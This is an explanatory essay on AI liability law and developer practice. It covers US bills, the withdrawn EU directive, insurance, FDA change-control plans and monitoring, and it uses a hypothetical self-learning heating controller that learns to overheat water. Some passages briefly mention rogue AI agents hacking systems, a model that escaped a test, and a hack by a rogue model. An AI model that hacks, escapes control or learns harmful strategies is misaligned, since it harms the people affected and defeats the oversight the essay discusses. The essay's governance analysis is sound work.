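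Existing American law is a further obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused a $400,000 injury, a $1 billion punitive award would be 2,500 times the compensation. Legislators could perhaps create a separate charge not meant as punishment, but courts would probably have to decide whether the limit applied to it.

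The heating controllers could not cause a disaster of this kind, so Weil's punitive damages would add nothing to the neighbour's award. Strict liability on its own would require the careful firm to pay the 400,000.

### Objections to strict liability

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He proposes a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) responds to this proposal in *The Case for AI Liability* and fears that a moratorium would leave a regulatory vacuum.

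In the boiler case, strict liability would add only a modest cost. At a risk of 1 in 20,000, each controller causes 20 of expected harm, so the careful firm would have to raise its price by about 20, plus the cost of insurance. A buyer who wouldn't pay the increase was getting a cheap controller partly at the neighbour's expense. Frazier's objection is more persuasive for products that benefit people who don't pay for them. A researcher who publishes a useful model for free can't raise a price to cover the liability, so strict liability might stop the researcher from publishing.

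Strict liability has never depended on control at the moment of the accident, though many people also think it unfair to hold developers liable for systems they no longer control. The mill owners in *Rylands* were liable even though they couldn't stop the water once it had broken through. The developer could have acted before release, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to do so. The objection is much stronger if somebody else made the system dangerous, as the landlord did by disabling the temperature limit, because making the developer pay would not make the landlord more careful.

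The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* compares advocates of AI liability with earlier tort reformers, who also believed they were doing good. It concedes that the advocates have a point, and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of AI systems' mistakes.

Other critics doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms at all. In *The Limits of Liability*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil (2024) agrees that existing tort law does too little to deter such harms. But he expects AI harms to be fairly easy to trace to a particular system and the people behind it, which makes liability a more suitable remedy. He accepts that the liability he proposes would be a weak tool if governments took over the leading AI companies, because governments are often immune from suit and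 officials respond more to political pressure than to financial incentives.

### Proposals in Washington

The White House wants AI companies to face the threat of lawsuits but not new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new regulation, according to Stanciuc. On 9 October, a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but this instruction gives victims no right to compensation.

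There is a reasonable case for the White House view, because courts can adapt old principles to facts that legislators didn't expect. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also presents lawsuits as a key remedy while federal legislation moves slowly. But existing law does not always make creators liable for what they build, and the careful firm's victim may have no claim. If officials want Bessent's principle to apply to every victim, they need to change the law.

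Senator Josh Hawley made a similar criticism at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents that he chaired on 30 September 2026. If AI companies make a product recklessly and it shuts down a hospital emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of his fellow Republicans were more concerned about falling behind China. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. AI executives had signed a voluntary commitment at the White House the day before, which President Trump called "morally binding".

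Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law's flexibility at the hearing but still wanted Congress to add to it. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers for cyberattacks by AI agents, with strict liability for serious injury or death. The neighbour's injury is serious enough for strict liability, but it did not come from a cyberattack.

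Other proposals differ in whom they would make liable and for what:

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Must the victim prove fault? | Stage | Would it reach the boiler case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers, for hacking by AI agents | Yes | Announced at the start of October 2026 | No, because nobody hacked anything |
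| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, for harm done by their agents | No | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Possibly, if the controller counts as an agent |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers, for catastrophic harm | No | Model text for legislators, July 2026 | No, because both the system and the harm are too small |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Anyone whose fault caused harm through AI | Yes, with help in proving it | Withdrawn in 2025 | Only against a careless firm |

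Hawley wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would amend the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The bill has separate tests for operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not install reasonable safeguards. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

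The bill would address the problem of proving intent, but it would not create strict liability. A developer that had installed reasonable safeguards would have a complete defence, so the victim of an agent that got around those safeguards would still get nothing. News reports from early October disagree about whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Graham wrote that they had, while LaCasse described only a plan to do so.

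Representative Lori Trahan's proposal, called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act according to Targeted News Service, goes further. Developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue, and the neighbour is a third party. It is the only proposal in the table under which the careful firm might have to pay. It would be difficult to persuade a court that a heating controller is an agent, because although it pursues a goal and acts without approval, Trahan presumably had more capable systems in mind.

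The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for legislators to adopt. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would treat frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, but only when it causes a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. It covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not apply to the heating controllers even if all 10,000 scalded someone.

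Within that narrow field, the bill would remove most of the defences developers could raise. A developer could not argue that its model acted on its own or unexpectedly. The bill would also void contracts that make customers indemnify the developer, and stop developers from relying on liability waivers or compulsory arbitration. Oddly, its thresholds mean that families might have to prove negligence or a defect if a model killed 99 people, but would not have to if it killed 100.

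Under the bill, anyone who publishes a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers would be strictly liable for all the catastrophic harm the model causes, apparently with no similar time limit. Publishing the weights could therefore narrow a developer's liability and eventually end it, which might appeal to a developer with a dangerous old model.

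A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) responds to developers' arguments that state product liability law does not apply to AI models. It would make little difference to the neighbour, because the controller is a physical product. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 is closer to the boiler case. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes the draft as combining negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers with limits on state AI regulation. A strict liability claim might still require the neighbour to prove a defect, as with the AI LEAD Act.

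Congress could instead stop developers from giving up control of their models. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require leading AI companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports penalties of up to $20 million per violation. A company probably could not meet that requirement for weights that strangers have already downloaded. The bill would not affect a maker of heating controllers, and penalties paid to the government would not compensate anybody.

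### The withdrawn European directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, alongside what became the 2024 product liability directive. It would have made fault easier to prove in national courts without introducing strict liability. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. People harmed by a firm that had taken proper care would still have had no claim under the directive.

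The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act and needed less regulation.

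Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it appears, because the 2024 directive already treats AI software much like a phone charger. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, since safety rules and fines do not pay a victim's hospital bills. She cites regulation as a reason not to add liability, which is almost the reverse of the White House's argument that liability is a reason not to regulate. Under either approach, a victim can go uncompensated if the regulator misses the danger or the court finds nobody at fault.

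A new European law could usefully cover harm that occurs before release. The 2024 directive applies only to products on the market or in service, so it would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test. Van Sparrentak wants an act that covers testing and development. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, also discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. Covering testing and development would not help the neighbour, who was injured 20 months after release.

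### Insurance and developers who cannot pay

Strict liability is of little use against a developer with little money. A firm that expected to pay every victim would buy the basic monitoring service, but a firm with only 50,000 in the bank can't lose more than that, so it would save the 150,000 and close the channel whether or not victims had to prove fault.

Insurance can restore the firm's incentive to keep control as well as pay the victim. At a scald risk of 1 in 10,000, and ignoring overheads, an insurer would charge 40 per controller without monitoring and 20 with it. Monitoring costs 15, so the insured firm would pay a total of 35 per controller if it kept control and 40 if it gave it up. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, explains that insurers find this difficult because AI models can fail in unpredictable ways, which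 makes foreseeability and causation hard to judge.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general liability policies, which normally cover a business when somebody gets hurt. A heating controller generates no text or images, so the boiler firm would probably keep its cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, to be used in some policies covering directors and professional mistakes. If similar wording spread to general liability policies, the firm could lose its cover for the neighbour's burn, and so could an installer that only fitted the controller.

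Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for cars. American nuclear law offers a model for much larger risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site, and all the operators share the cost of an accident that exceeds it. A similar pool might suit the few companies that train frontier models, though it would not cover the largest disasters that worry Weil. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for more research on combining approaches to liability for AI agents, since each has limitations.

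A duty to insure would also need to last as long as the danger. Many policies cover only accidents that happen while the policy is in force. If the boiler firm stopped paying premiums when it closed the channel in February 2028, it could have no cover for the scald in October. A law aimed at developers that give up control would have to make them buy several years of cover first.

An earlier European proposal did not account for this. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. A company in the boiler firm's position counted as an operator only if it supported the system "on a continuous basis". Even if heating controllers had been on the high-risk list, the firm could have argued that its duty to insure them ended when it closed the update channel.

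## What a developer should do before and after letting a system change

An insurer pricing cover for the boiler firm would want to know what a controller could learn, how soon anyone would notice a dangerous strategy, and what would happen once support ended. The firm can give good answers only if it worked them out before it started selling.

A maker of heating controllers can borrow from two sets of rules for systems that are expected to change, though neither exists to decide damages claims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI get future changes approved in advance. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has rules on learning that a developer planned before release, and on monitoring afterwards.

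### Setting the range of permitted change

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs fresh permission from the FDA. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the agency reviews a set of future changes when it first authorises the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), considers this particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain:

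- *The planned modifications*, such as retraining the software to read images from a new scanner.
- *The method* for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results a new version must achieve before anyone uses it.
- *An impact assessment*, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and others without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, together with a plan for modifying it later.

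This approach works best when a manufacturer tests each new version before releasing it. Nobody tests what a heating controller learns on its own in a customer's home, so the boiler firm's plan would have to limit what learning can change instead of listing each change.

The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a system it classes as high-risk is substantially modified. *Article 43* (European Commission online edition) exempts planned learning from reassessment only if the developer also described it in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that developers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition avoids later paperwork, but the developer must show that everything it covers is safe.

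For the boiler, a good plan would let the controller choose when to heat the water but keep the tank between 50 and 55 degrees Celsius. Permitting "any setting that lowers the bill" would be far too broad. The lower limit matters because legionella, bacteria that cause a dangerous form of pneumonia, can grow in lukewarm water. A separate thermostat that the learning software cannot adjust would enforce the upper limit, for about 5 per controller. If the thermostat fails, the tank's temperature sensor will show a reading above 55.

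The plan should cover changes to tools, data sources, safeguards and human oversight as well as to the model, as CERRE's list does. The end of the owner's veto in month 12 itself counts as a change to human oversight, so the boiler firm would have had to explain in advance why its controllers would be safe without the veto.

### Testing at the edges

The neighbour's engineer found dangerous learning in 3 of 1,000 simulated runs. If 0.3% is the true rate, a firm that ran 100 simulations would have had a 74% chance of seeing no problem. With 1,000 runs, that chance falls to 5%.

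Even if *n* runs produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that fewer than 3 controllers in 10,000 will learn to overheat would therefore take about 10,000 runs without a failure.

The firm should focus its tests on unusual conditions, such as a spike in energy prices, an empty house, a broken sensor or an old boiler. A realistic simulator is expensive even though computing time is cheap, and extra runs don't help if the simulator leaves out the condition that matters. If controllers in real houses start using settings that never appeared in the tests, that is a warning sign.

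The firm should also look for *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. Suppose a controller provides hotter water in the mornings, so the family starts showering then. The controller treats those showers as a sign of demand for hotter water in the mornings, and heats it further. The firm could detect the loop by switching off learning in a few hundred houses and comparing them with the rest.

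### Triggers and baseline copies

The firm should decide before release what will make it freeze a controller or roll it back. A freeze stops further learning but leaves the current strategy in place, so it won't help if the controller is already overheating the tank. A rollback restores an earlier version, which may learn the same strategy again. The firm should therefore roll back a controller that is overheating the tank, then freeze it.

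One sensible trigger for freezing a controller would be three attempts in a week to exceed 55 degrees. The separate thermostat would block each attempt, so the freeze would happen before anyone was in danger. Freezing a controller loses about 90 in energy savings, so if 1% of controllers were frozen by mistake, false alarms would cost an average of only 0.90 per controller sold.

The firm should keep the baseline and its test results so that it can roll the system back. It should also lodge a second copy with an independent company, so that the copy survives if the firm goes bankrupt and nobody can accuse the firm of altering it. Each controller could also save a dated copy of its weights every month. At one megabyte a copy, 20 years of copies would fit on a very cheap memory chip. The firm should restore the baseline once a year and repeat the original tests to check that it still works.

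*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) argues that liability should push firms towards this kind of record-keeping. Under its proposal, a firm that breaks the law would have to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it to fix the problem. The paper also points out that retraining can cost a firm more than it gains, even when society would benefit. The boiler firm's model is small, so the cost of retraining is less of an excuse for it than for the developer of a large language model.

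### Monitoring, investigating and warning

*Article 72* of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Closing the only channel that supplies this data would probably breach that duty, so the act limits how completely such a developer can give up control. The act's logging rule, reproduced in *Article 12 Record-Keeping* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires records that help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications.

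A developer should monitor both the part that changed and any systems that rely on it. In a hypothetical example from CERRE, one hospital system scores patients' surgical risk, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but shifts its scores. The second system may then miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it.

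People are poor at watching for rare faults. Kretschmer and colleagues object that AI systems produce too many results for humans to check, that a sample may miss the rare dangerous ones, and that people often react too late. In the boiler example, an inspector who checked 100 of the 10,000 controllers at random would have about a 74% chance of missing all 30 dangerous ones. An automatic alarm on every controller would be more likely to catch them.

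Each alert needs a named person to act on it, a deadline and someone with authority to stop the system. OpenAI's June alert prevented nothing because staff let the tests continue. The firm also needs its customers' current addresses in case it has to warn them. If no alerts arrive for months, the alarm may have failed, so the firm should test it from time to time by sending a fake fault through the system.

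Keeping hot-water records reduces privacy, because they reveal when people are at home. The firm could keep temperatures and settings for the product's whole life but delete more detailed data on a fixed schedule.

### When monitoring produces evidence against the developer

If the log contains 40 overheating alerts that nobody responded to, the neighbour's lawyer can prove that the firm knew of the danger, and an American jury may award punitive damages. A firm that collected no data would avoid this problem, and in the EU it might also gain a defence by closing its update channel.

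Hiding the results is a poor solution. In the United States, a company can usually keep its requests for legal advice confidential, but not the underlying facts, so sending the temperature readings to a lawyer does not make them confidential. A company can normally delete old data on a fixed schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records after that to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

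The firm should collect the data it is prepared to act on and record what it did in response. A note that two alerts came from faulty sensors, which the firm replaced, would help its defence. Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls, even for systems that exceed their intended limits. Careful records will sometimes help a claimant win, but a developer has to accept that risk to get the safety benefits of monitoring.

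### Ending support

Before giving up control, the firm should choose among these options:

| Option | Main advantage | Cost per controller | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | It learns nothing new | About 90 in lost energy savings | It performs worse as the household changes |
| Leave a minimal stop | It works without the firm and preserves the savings | About 5 | The stop does not operate when someone tests it |
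| Transfer duties to a successor | Someone can still make repairs | About 15 for basic monitoring, plus the handover | The successor cannot deliver a trial update |
| Withdraw the product | It removes the danger from every home that returns a controller | At least 600 in refunds | Owners keep using the controllers |

Withdrawing all 10,000 controllers would cost at least 6 million, or 600 each. With a loss of 400,000 per scald, withdrawal makes sense only if each controller's risk of causing one is above about 1 in 667 and nothing cheaper would work. A minimal stop is the obvious choice for the boiler because one temperature limit covers the main danger.

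A general-purpose agent has no single quantity to limit, so the developer could make its permission to act without approval expire unless somebody renews it. The boiler firm instead let supervision expire while the system kept learning.

A successor needs information and resources as well as a contract. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets out what an original developer must normally give a company that takes over responsibility for a modified high-risk system, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The rule concerns modification rather than the end of support, but the list is a good start for any handover. The boiler firm's successor would also need the baseline copies, the keys for installing updates, customers' addresses and enough money to do the work. GE HealthCare,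 which bought the maker of Caption Guidance in 2023, is an example of a successor with ample resources.

Whichever option it chooses, the firm should send a final safety update, test the stop and tell owners exactly what to check. It should keep its records until at least February 2037, when claims under the EU directive for injuries like the neighbour's generally expire.

### When the EU's high-risk duties apply

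The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

The second date could matter to the boiler firm, because gas appliances are among those products. AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it only improves performance. The firm could not rely on a narrower definition in the law on gas appliances, because the Commission's draft guidelines use only the AI Act's definition, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. The original controller would therefore probably qualify if it ran a gas boiler. With an independent temperature limit, its failure would be much less likely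 to hurt anyone, so it might not qualify, which gives firms a good reason to fit one.

The controllers from February 2027 are not subject to these duties anyway, because the act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The firm could keep selling identical units after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements, but a major safety redesign might make those requirements apply. This unfortunately discourages safety redesigns after that date, and a firm planning one would do well to finish it before August 2028.

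### What compliance proves in court

Compliance shows that a developer met certain requirements at a certain time, but a damages claim depends on whether the product was safe enough or whether the developer took enough care. The *Restatement (Third)* on products treats compliance only as evidence in the maker's favour, as the AI LEAD Act would. Some states give it more weight. In Texas, for example, a manufacturer that met a mandatory federal standard for the relevant risk can be presumed not liable unless the claimant rebuts the presumption.

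FDA approval can give a manufacturer much stronger protection, depending on the type of review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let claims proceed over a device that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to an older one. Most AI devices take that easier route. An approved change plan may therefore protect a manufacturer from most claims if its device passed the most demanding review, but may only be helpful evidence if the device took the easier route.

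Under the EU liability directive, complying with a legal requirement gives a manufacturer a defence only if the compliance caused the defect. No law forced the boiler firm to leave out a temperature limiter, so a certificate would not give it this defence.

### The redesigned boiler

Suppose the firm had followed this procedure. Its controllers have the separate thermostat, the automatic rollback and monthly copies of their weights, and have passed 10,000 simulated runs. In month 12 the firm sends a final update, checks that the thermostats work, tells owners how to test them and closes the update channel.

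The limiter costs 5 per controller, the testing another 5, and the storage and rollback 3, for a total of 13. The original design caused 40 of expected harm per controller. If the redesign leaves a 1 in 20,000 risk of a serious scald, as for the careful firm considered earlier, the expected harm falls to 20, so the firm spends 13 to prevent 20 of expected harm.

If one of these controllers still scalds the neighbour, the claims look quite different:

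| Claim | Original controller | Redesigned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, where the neighbour must show a better design | Strong | Weak |
| Design defect, under the consumer-expectations test | Strong | Still strong, because nobody expects scalding water |
| Failure to warn | Plausible | Weak, if owners received clear instructions |
| Negligence in giving up control | Strong | Weak |
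| Manufacturing defect | Poor | Strong, if the thermostat was faulty when sold |
| EU product liability | Strong | Plausible, because a court may presume a defect |

In the EU, the baseline copy and the logs would help the firm prove that a defect arose after it lost control of the thermostat. If the thermostat had worked for years and then worn out, the firm might win on that basis, unless the neighbour showed that the thermostat should have lasted longer.

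A thermostat faulty from the start would give the neighbour a simpler claim than the learned strategy did. The neighbour could prove a manufacturing defect without explaining what the controller had learned or proposing a better design, and the firm's 10,000 simulations would be no defence.
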